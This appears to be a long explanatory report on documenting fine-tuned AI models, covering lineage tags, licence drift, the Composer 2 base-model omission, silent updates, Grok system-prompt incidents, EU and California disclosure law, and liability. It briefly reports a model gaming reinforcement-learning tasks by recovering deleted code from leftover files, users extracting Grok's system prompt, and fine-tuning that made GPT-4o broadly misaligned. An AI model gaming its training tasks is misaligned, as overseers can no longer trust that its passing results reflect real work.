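Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the tags of all 1.86 million models then on the site, along with any model cards. A person who uploads a fine-tuned model can add a tag that begins "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the parent's name. The researchers used these tags to link each model to its parent, and did the same for quantised models, adapters such as LoRA files, and merges, which blend the weights of several models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has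 147 models over five generations. IBM's own model has 18 children, only two of which have children. Some other lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

These trees are incomplete because uploaders write the tags themselves. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models have a tag naming a parent. Some of the others have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch, but nobody knows how many are unlabelled derivatives.

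### Model cards get shorter

When a model and its derivative both have model cards, the derivative's card is on average about half as long, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derivative models have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found this wording only on fine-tuned models and adapters, so they suspect it comes from fine-tuning software.

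Length is a crude measure of a card's quality, because a child model's card can link to the parent's test results instead of repeating them. Software can also record some facts more reliably than a person would. Hugging Face's training library, for example, can copy the learning rate and the number of passes through the data straight from the run, but it leaves the description of the training data blank. The supplier might therefore learn the hobbyist's exact learning rate but nothing about the training examples.

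Automatic tools can't fill that gap later, either. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a system. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated these lists from the pages of 97,940 Hugging Face models and scored them for completeness. The average score was 54.31 out of 100. Most lists identified the model adequately but lacked the details specific to AI.

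### How many models name their training data?

*How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 14% of about 159,000 Hugging Face models disclosed their training datasets. This figure is widely repeated, but the data are from February 2023, nearly four years ago, and most of the models on the site today didn't exist then.

Of 159,132 models, 22,572 had a tag naming a dataset. Because people might name their data elsewhere on the card, the researchers also read 389 cards, chosen from the most downloaded models for each kind of task. They found some information about training data on 226 of them, or 58%, though a summary box in the paper gives 61%. Only 143 of those 226 models had the tag, so a count of tags would have missed more than a third of them.

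The 58% figure is generous because a card could qualify by naming a dataset that outsiders can't obtain. For example, the card for one version of GPT-2 names WebText, which OpenAI never released. None of the cards for the 62 reinforcement-learning models in the sample named a dataset, but 56 linked to a collection of training environments. A card format that has a place only for datasets is a poor fit for such models.

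Newer counts of tags give lower shares. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 136,890 models, or 7.1%, named a dataset in their tags. That is six times as many models as in 2023, but the site has grown twelvefold. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports 24%, but only of the 33,964 language models that had any metadata about datasets. That is about 16% of all 52,227 language models in the study.

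None of these figures shows whether fine-tuning data are less documented than pre-training data. A dataset tag on the hobbyist's model could refer to either. Popular models also tend to be better documented than these overall counts suggest.

### Licences become more permissive

A licence sets the conditions for using and sharing a model. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that in about 15% of them, or roughly 48,000, the child had a different licence from its parent. The changes tended to be from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones, or to "copyleft" ones, which let people reuse a work if they share the result on the same terms.

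Google's licence for its Gemma models bans some uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on a copy of the agreement. When people changed the licence on a Gemma derivative, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Others replaced a non-commercial licence with MIT, which allows commercial use.

The hobbyist generally can't cancel Google's conditions by choosing a different label, so a supplier that reads only the newest card could unknowingly break those conditions. Laufer and colleagues think the drift shows that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness seems just as likely, since the researchers observed only the labels, not why developers chose them.

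The full licence terms are often missing too. In the sample used for *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 93.4% of models and 96.5% of datasets had no separate licence file. Researchers can trace licences from a dataset to a finished application only when the model between them names its data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of such chains, therefore covers only the 7.1% of models that name their data. Its researchers don't know whether licence compliance is better or worse among the other models.

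### Composer 2

Companies can also fail to name a parent model they know. On March 19, 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that the launch post described the model's coding as "frontier-level" and gave its prices and test scores. The post didn't mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

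According to VentureBeat, a user called Fynn found out within hours by intercepting messages between Cursor's software and its servers. One of them contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", in which "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did so again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports instead that Kimi employees discovered the connection by examining the model, though both accounts may be true.

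Cursor confirmed it the same day. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time. Lee Robinson, an employee, said that about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. (The Decoder describes it as a quarter of the pre-training, a narrower claim.) EU guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one once the modification uses a third as much computing as the original model. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot, far above that threshold.

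Moonshot didn't object. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". VentureBeat still suspects that Cursor may not at first have met the licence's requirement to credit Kimi.

Cursor hasn't said why it left Kimi out. The Decoder thinks Cursor didn't want to admit that it couldn't build a leading model from scratch, and VentureBeat adds that a Chinese base is sensitive for some American customers. The omission kept useful information from customers. Thomson Reuters, which also built on a Chinese model, tested that model for political slant and edited the weights to reduce the slant. A Composer 2 customer wouldn't have known to ask Cursor whether it had checked for the same problem.

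Cursor soon corrected the record. Rush's post on the company's website, *A technical report on Composer 2*, names Kimi K2.5 in its second sentence. The main text of Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the methods in detail but is vague about the data.

| Part of the work | What Cursor discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a base | The other candidates, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and how Cursor compared them | How much computing Moonshot had used |
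| Further pre-training | A "code-dominated" mixture, used first in shorter passages and then in longer ones | The datasets' names, sizes and licences |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A short phase on selected coding tasks | The number of examples and who wrote them |
| Reinforcement learning | The categories of task and many of the rewards | The number of tasks and where they came from |

The report also shows how a training run can change while it is under way. Cursor's researchers watched the model for bad habits and added rewards when they saw one. For example, the model began writing long chains of reasoning in its code comments. A list of the final rewards would therefore not explain what the model had learned earlier in the run. An investigator would also need to know when the researchers added each reward.

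Cursor started from Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, and this time it published some of the mistakes in its training. In one kind of task, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. Cursor found that the model sometimes recovered details of the deleted code from leftover files instead. An outsider who knew only the name of the base model could hardly have guessed this.

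### Silent updates

Even a complete record describes a model at only one moment. After release, a provider can train the model further, edit its system prompt, change the filters that block some answers, or send requests to a different model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects users and the provider doesn't disclose it.

They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Using public documents and ordinary customer access, they answered 29 questions about each company, such as whether it announces changes in a model's behaviour. Some questions were worth more than one point, for a maximum of 37. The average score was 16.4, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest, with 8, and OpenAI highest, with 23. The table shows some of the results.

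| What the company does | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Uses dates or version numbers in model names | 9 |
| Publishes measured safety results | 7 |
| Explains how customers can stay on one fixed version | 5 |
| Lists which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets an outsider match the model in use to its published safety tests | 0 |

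Anthropic was the only company that named the version it had tested, and it did so only in part. Some of its scores for dangerous abilities were the highest from several internal versions, not the scores of the released model.

The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 gives safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can request a dated version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't identify which dated version produced the results. Other names stay the same while the model changes. DeepSeek's customers could request "deepseek-chat" throughout a 19-month period in which the company documented ten releases under that name.

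This could easily mislead the bank. If its software supplier had used "deepseek-chat" to draft replies to customers, the supplier's logs would show the same model name for replies from March and November. An investigator who tested the current model might find nothing wrong with it, even if the March version had caused the problem.

The company hosting a model can introduce further differences. Abraham and Bucknall asked seven hosts four questions. Six met three of the four standards, and Fireworks AI, the host in the Composer 2 case, met two. Only Together AI stated how it had quantised each model. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, so the same model can behave differently there. Amazon planned to keep offering Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service.

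The researchers argue that providers could do better, because one host, Replicate, already does. It gives each version of a model a hash, a code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do. A tester can write down the hash and later check that Replicate still offers the same version. That would help, but a customer who can't inspect the files still has to trust the host to report the right hash.

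Six of the nine companies also have terms that forbid independent benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere bans it explicitly. The others mostly forbid using their services to develop competing products. Abraham and Bucknall counted that as a restriction on benchmarking, which is a fairly strict reading.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed. The paper shows signs of inconsistency, giving the number of companies that document changes in behaviour as both four and three in the same sentence. The zero in the table is more reliable because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

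### Grok's system prompt

The scorecard doesn't cover the wording of system prompts, because outsiders generally can't inspect the ones in use. Three incidents in 2025 with Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, show how much that wording can matter.

In February, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's founder, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

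On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, bypassing the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

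In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, not the underlying language model. The update was live for 16 hours and brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist.

Even a complete list of Grok's training data would not have shown the prompt change that led to its May 14 replies. Someone investigating those replies would have needed the prompt, the time of the change and the name of the person who made it, and only xAI had that information.

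Publishing the prompts helped somewhat. In July, anyone could read a recently added line in the public version that instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Many people suspected that line, and xAI removed it. But xAI cited other instructions in its later explanation, and outsiders could not check which ones Grok had actually received.

Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to disclose changes to system prompts, filters, search tools and similar components within a fixed period. In principle, such a rule would cover all three Grok incidents. But xAI described two of the changes as unauthorised, and an employee who bypasses a review is unlikely to file a disclosure. The rule would work only if software recorded every change automatically, whether or not anyone had approved it.

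## What must be disclosed about fine-tuning data by law?

A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union must publish a summary of its training data, including post-training data, though a few sentences on the post-training data are usually enough. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model almost never has to publish anything under the same rules. California's law covers ordinary fine-tuning, but only for generative AI that the public can use, so it probably wouldn't apply to the bank's complaints sorter either.

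### What the EU requires from original developers

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, separately from the products that companies build on them. Article 53 gives each model's provider, normally the original developer, four duties:

- It must keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request.
- It must give a shorter version to companies that build the model into their own systems.
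- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

Two annexes to the Act set out what the private documents must contain. The version for regulators must give the origin of the data and the number of data points, and describe how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned the data and checked for unsuitable sources and bias. The version for downstream companies covers only the type and origin of the data and how the provider curated them. Neither annex requires a separate account of post-training data.

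The bank's software supplier could therefore learn something about the lab's data privately, but it couldn't insist on knowing how many demonstrations the lab had bought. The bank's customers have no right to either document. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare these two documents unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary.

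These duties began on August 2, 2025. For models already on the EU market by then, developers have until August 2, 2027.

### What goes into the public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must fill in. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pre-training to post-training, but the form sorts data by source, not by stage.

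| Kind of data | What the provider must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and ratings from paid contractors | A short description, under "other sources" | The number of examples, the supplier and the contractors' instructions |
| Users' conversations and other usage data | Whether it used them, from which products, and whether they are text, images or something else | How many, and for what kind of training |
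| Text generated by other AI models | The names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and some information about other models | The amount and the prompts |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and whether they are text, images or something else | The rightsholders' names |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, and a general description of the rest | Each dataset's share of the total |
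| Customers' data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose | Nothing | Everything |

The last row applies to the bank. If the bank had uploaded its 5,000 complaints to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, OpenAI's summary wouldn't have had to mention them. The summary also doesn't have to include documents that a system retrieves while it is running, unless the model learns from them.

The form has only three size ranges for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The figure combines all sources. A developer that pre-trained on 5 trillion tokens and doubled its post-training data from 1 billion tokens to 2 billion would tick the same box as before.

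The rule on naming public datasets also works badly for fine-tuning, because developers have to name large datasets such as Common Crawl but hardly ever a set of demonstrations. A dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. If a developer pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, a public fine-tuning dataset would need to contain roughly 300 billion tokens before the developer had to name it. The 939,000 post-training examples that Ai2 published for OLMo 2 would come to less than 1 billion tokens even at 1,000 tokens each.

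The form requires more detail about synthetic data. A developer that distilled Claude or GPT, or used another model's feedback to guide reinforcement learning, has to name that model. This could embarrass the Chinese companies that American agencies accuse of distillation, if the accusations are right. But developers don't have to report using AI to "clean or enrich" data, so one whose model labelled 100,000 real complaints might argue that it had only enriched them.

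These choices follow from the summary's purpose. The Commission wants it to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright, without exposing trade secrets. The form requires large companies to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, by amount of content taken, which is useful to rightsholders such as newspapers. Instructions to contractors, for example about flattery, don't affect anyone's copyright. Kochetkov points out that the summary is the only routine source of information for rightsholders who want to check whether a developer respected their wishes.

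Readers can learn more about post-training when a developer publishes separate summaries for a base model and its instruction-following version. If the second summary refers to the first, it needs to cover only the added training data. OpenLLM France has published separate summaries for its Luciole base model and Luciole Instruct. The Swiss AI Initiative used a single summary for four Apertus models, two of which are instruction-following versions.

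### Most published summaries get mediocre grades

Large developers were slow to publish training-data summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found only four labelled summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The search found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. A Tech Policy Press article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, suggests that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission couldn't yet enforce it.

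By early December the number had risen to 80, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an ongoing study by the same Dublin group. The lab also has a preliminary list of 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it couldn't find one.

The lab grades summaries with up to 242 checks, of which 46 concern scraped data and 14 concern user data. One person scores each summary and a second reviews the scores with the first, so their judgments aren't independent. The method also treats optional information as required, so a poor grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

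All four labelled summaries in the January search scored 100% for transparency about user data, but a perfect score can mean very little because that part of the form consists mostly of yes-or-no questions. Phi-4's document omitted the section and scored 0%. Its answer to a question about public data was that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 summary lost points on synthetic data because it omitted the field for models available on the market and included their details in the next field.

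Of the 64 summaries graded by December, six got an A or A+ for transparency, all from European organisations (Pleias, OpenLLM France, the Swiss AI Initiative and Aleph Alpha). OpenAI's six summaries each got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4's got a D+ for both.

IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but four of its Granite models are on the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries. Writer, which came second on the Index, has two models on the list. The summaries may exist, and the lab may have failed to find them. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complains that it found some summaries almost by accident. OpenAI, for example, keeps its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from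 its model documentation.

The August review found other problems that matter for fine-tuning. Many developers were unclear about synthetic data, even though the form has fields for it. Google used one document for a whole family of models, though it had trained them differently. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers couldn't tell whether one model was based on the other. If it was, OpenAI might not have needed to publish a separate summary.

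Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, adds that companies report all this themselves, with no audit, and that the form records whether they used a kind of data but not how much. A lab that trained on 50 user conversations and one that trained on 50 million would both tick "yes".

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now check some of these answers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since August 2 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, but not these powers.

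The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says the Commission contacted developers that hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request gets another, and then risks a fine.

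The lab's count rose from 39 to 80 between early August and early December, so enforcement may be having an effect. But 12 of the 80 are ungraded summaries from Microsoft, many of them for older models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, and the lab may have become better at finding documents.

The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the form properly and can demand the more detailed documentation behind it, but it won't check whether the developer used a particular book or website. For post-training data, the private documentation is probably more informative than the summary, because it must include the number of data points and how the developer obtained them.

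The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for downstream providers. The bank's software supplier could use the channel if a lab refused to give it the required documentation. Neither the tool nor the channel would get a customer any information about the bank's 5,000 complaints.

### When does a fine-tuner become a provider?

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the original developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's guidelines say this means the modification must use more than a third as much computing as the original training.

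A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the program does about two calculations per parameter to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to change the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needed about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The table compares this with further training of the same model.

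| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pre-training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| The one-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Adding knowledge on the scale of Thomson Reuters | 200 billion | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.3% |
| A substantial fine-tuning job | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0007% |
| The bank's 5,000 complaints, 100 tokens each, read three times | 1.5 million | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00001% |

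The threshold is 50,000 times the size of the job with 100 million tokens. The bank would need about 17 billion complaints of that length, with three training passes over each, to reach it.

Even Thomson Reuters probably falls below the threshold. It trained the same network as Alibaba, so the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens. The 200 billion tokens it used to add knowledge would exceed a third of Alibaba's total only if Alibaba had trained on fewer than 600 billion, which is half what AI21 reported for a much less prominent model in 2024. Reinforcement learning would have to have used far more computing than that stage to put Thomson Reuters over the threshold.

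Cursor says its own training of Composer 2 used three times as much computing as the training of the base model, Kimi K2.5, or nine times the threshold. Cursor might argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose, since the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. But Microsoft has published summaries for its own coding models.

If the rules apply to Composer 2 and Cursor offered it in the EU at launch, Cursor should have published a summary that day. The summary form has a field for the name of any model the provider modified, so customers would have learned about Kimi K2.5 without anyone intercepting messages. The rest of the summary would have covered only Cursor's own training data. Neither Composer 2 nor Kimi K2.5 appears on the AI Accountability Lab's lists of published and missing summaries.

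If a modifier can't reasonably find out or estimate how much computation the original developer used, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. The law firm Freshfields gives this threshold as a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The second fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. For the model with 70 billion parameters, it would set the threshold at 3.3 × 10²², about 63 times lower than the ordinary one. A company that added 200 billion tokens would exceed the fallback while using far less than a third of the original model's training compute. Companies should rarely need the fallback for open-weight models, because the number of parameters is public and developers usually disclose the number of tokens, even when they disclose little else. Customers who fine-tune closed models often know neither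 figure, but their jobs are so small that this hardly matters.

### Is compute a good proxy for changed behaviour?

The European Commission deliberately chose a high threshold. Its *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning should not create new duties, and presents this as a way to support innovation. Compute is a rough sign of whether a modification has changed the model significantly, and a company can estimate it before training starts. A high compute threshold also limits the paperwork to companies that can afford it, since they can already pay to train on trillions of tokens.

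This is a reasonable approximation for capabilities, since a model usually needs a lot of training to become much more capable, but it is a poor one for behaviour. OpenAI's researchers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 wrong answers about subjects such as car maintenance. At 500 tokens per example, the same training on the 70-billion-parameter model would fall about 1.7 million times below the threshold. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College changed Qwen's political answers partly by editing its weights directly, which isn't training in the ordinary sense.

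Harmless data can also cause problems at this scale. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list the accidental loss of safety training among the main risks of open-weight models. The framework comes from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the organisation Concordia AI, so at least one company that releases such models recognises the problem.

The one-third figure is only indicative. The test is whether the model has changed significantly, so in principle the Commission could decide that a small modification met it. But the Commission's FAQ describes the threshold as the point at which a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, so companies below it can reasonably assume that these duties don't apply.

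The bank may still have duties under other laws. EU data-protection law, for example, requires it to tell customers what it uses their personal data for. The bank doesn't have to publish a description of the training file.

### California and the US government

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites, and it defines training to include fine-tuning. A company counts as a developer if it "substantially modifies" a system for public use, which includes any update, by fine-tuning or otherwise, that materially changes the system's functionality or performance. Because the law has no compute threshold, a company that used 1/50,000 of the compute in the EU's threshold could still have to describe its data in California.

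The summary has to cover twelve points. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the approximate number of data points
- whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- when the developer or others collected the data
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

For labelled datasets, the developer must also describe the types of labels. If the law covered the sorter, the bank would have to list its four teams as labels, but it would not have to disclose who chose the label for each complaint or what instructions they followed. The law also does not require a developer to separate fine-tuning data from pre-training data.

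The sorter probably falls outside AB 2013, because only the bank's staff use it and it picks from four names instead of generating content. The law probably would apply if the bank fine-tuned a chatbot to answer customers' complaints directly. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement may depend on California's general law against unfair business practices.

xAI's lawsuit hasn't stopped the law so far. The federal government has opposed state rules of this kind more generally. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so developers have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

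Federal agencies can also obtain information as customers. Under M-26-04, a White House budget office memorandum from the same month, agencies buying language models must get at least an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They can request more, including information about pre-training and post-training.

The memorandum carries out an earlier executive order against ideological bias in government AI, so it focuses mainly on whether training gave a model a political slant. Under the order, agencies are to avoid requiring weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. A vendor could probably satisfy an agency by explaining what it trained the model to do, without handing over any training examples. The disclosure requirements are contract terms, so the vendor owes the information to the agency, not to the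 public.

### China's rule on labelling

China regulates the rules given to people who label training data, which the EU's public form and California's law both leave out. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to write clear labelling rules, train the labellers, and check samples of their work. If regulators ask during an inspection, a provider must explain these rules and the sources, size and types of its training data. The measures cover both pre-training and later training, regardless of how much compute is used.

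The Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't cover an internal complaints sorter either. But if a bank fine-tuned a public chatbot on labelled complaints, a Chinese regulator could demand the instructions its clerks had followed to decide what counted as fraud, though the bank's customers couldn't.

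## Who is answerable when an adapted model causes harm?

In the EU, a person injured by an adapted model can usually claim compensation from the company that sold the finished product, even if that company was careful. It is much harder to find out which company in the chain caused the fault, and until someone does, nobody can be sure of fixing it.

An organisation is accountable when it has to explain its actions to somebody who can impose consequences if the explanation isn't good enough, which Cobbe and colleagues call a "forum". For example, a developer might describe its system to a regulator, which could then fine the developer or order a redesign. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, distinguishes accountability from transparency and liability, which on their own are "publication without consequence" and "punishment without proof" respectively.

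A court or other forum needs evidence of what caused a harm to judge a company's explanation of it. If a court can't tell whether a harmful answer came from the training data or the prompt, the company that chose the data and the company that wrote the prompt can blame each other. The court could still make one of them pay, which would help the victim. But if it picked the wrong company, the other would have little reason to correct its mistake.

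### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, often no single person is responsible for all of it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified this problem of "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four barriers for machine learning.

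If the people who build a system all work for one company, that company can answer for them. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this solution isn't available in AI supply chains, because several companies each control a part and usually none controls the whole. Parts that passed their own tests can also fail in combination, since each company may have tested for different dangers. The companies involved can even change from one request to the next, because one system's output may trigger a call to another company's service.

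In later work, Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the company at the end of the chain may not know about a risk. A supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential, the supplier may not know either, or the risk may come from combining several suppliers' work. Making suppliers disclose what they know would solve only the first problem.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that people may blame the model itself and overlook those who shaped it, such as whoever wrote an ambiguous instruction to contractors. *No One to Blame* (2026) looks for conditions that can leave nobody accountable. It finds several in an open-source AI agent with a five-layer supply chain, but concludes that accountability is still possible in theory under most such conditions.

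### A triage assistant that misses heart attacks

Suppose a clinic uses a chat assistant that asks patients to type in their symptoms, then tells them to go to hospital, book an appointment or rest at home. A small vendor built it by fine-tuning an open-weight model on 8,000 past conversations between nurses and patients, each labelled with the nurse's decision.

After a year, the clinic checks the records of 300 patients who turned out to be having heart attacks. The assistant had sent 180 of the 200 men (90%) to hospital, but only 70 of the 100 women (70%). One of the other 30 women, aged 58, had reported nausea, tiredness and an aching jaw. She rested at home and suffered permanent heart damage.

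Women are more likely than men to have a heart attack without chest pain, so there are at least five plausible explanations.

| Possible cause | What may have gone wrong | Evidence that would help | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its pre-training text described heart attacks mainly as men have them | The base model's answers to the same messages; the pre-training text | Anyone can test the base model if its weights are public; only the developer has the full text |
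| Post-training | Contractors preferred calm, reassuring answers | A comparison of the model before and after post-training; the contractors' instructions | The developer and its data supplier |
| Vendor's data | The nurses had missed heart attacks in women | The 8,000 conversations, and what later happened to those patients | The vendor has the conversations; the clinics they came from have the medical records |
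| Prompt | It said to send patients to hospital if they reported chest pain | The version of the prompt in use that day | The vendor |
| Clinic's use | Staff stopped checking the assistant's advice to rest at home | Logs, staff rotas and the vendor's instructions for use | The clinic |

The vendor could narrow this down by running the 100 women's messages again and changing one part at a time. The results might look like this, with invented numbers for how many of the women each version sends to hospital:

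| | Neutral prompt | Vendor's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88 | 85 |
| Fine-tuned model | 84 | 70 |

The vendor's prompt alone loses 3 referrals and the fine-tuning alone loses 4, but together they lose 18, so 11 come from the combination. Perhaps the prompt emphasised chest pain, and the nurses' decisions had trained the model to give other symptoms less weight. In this case the vendor supplied both parts. If the clinic had written the prompt, each organisation could show that its part did little harm by itself.

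This test still wouldn't show that the nurses' labels were wrong. To find that out, the vendor would have to correct the labels using the patients' later medical records, train the model again and compare the results. It would need help from the clinics that hold those records. The injured woman can't run any of these tests. She may have a copy of her own conversation, and perhaps the clinic's figures if it shares them.

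### The EU's new product liability rules

A new EU directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. If the vendor launched the assistant in 2025, the earlier 1985 rules would apply at first. But according to DataGuidance, a legal information service, a substantial modification counts as putting a new product on the market, even if it comes from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. Retraining the assistant in 2027 could therefore bring it under the new rules.

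The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Companies that develop AI systems count as manufacturers, and a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless. In the triage case:

- **The vendor** is liable as the manufacturer of the finished assistant, including any defect it inherited from the base model.
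- **The original developer** may also be liable if the model was a defective component. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that gave the model away would probably not be liable. If a company released the weights for free to attract customers to its cloud service, a court might have to decide whether that was commercial.
- **The clinic** isn't a manufacturer if it only uses the assistant, though it could be liable for negligence under national law. If it had built the assistant for its own use, it would count as a manufacturer.

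A clinic that substantially modified the vendor's assistant without the vendor's involvement could also become a manufacturer. Its defence could be to prove that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed. That is workable for someone who fits new brakes to a car. For a modified model, it would be easier with a separate LoRA adapter than after full fine-tuning. Under the Directive, whether a modification is substantial depends on how it affects risk, not on how much computing it took, so a small fine-tuning job could qualify even if it was far below the AI Act's one-third threshold.

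An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, as Chambers' *Defective by design* explains. The Directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. The woman presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The clinic's figures for men and women might be enough.
2. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence that it has, with protection for trade secrets.
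3. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. It also does so if the assistant broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

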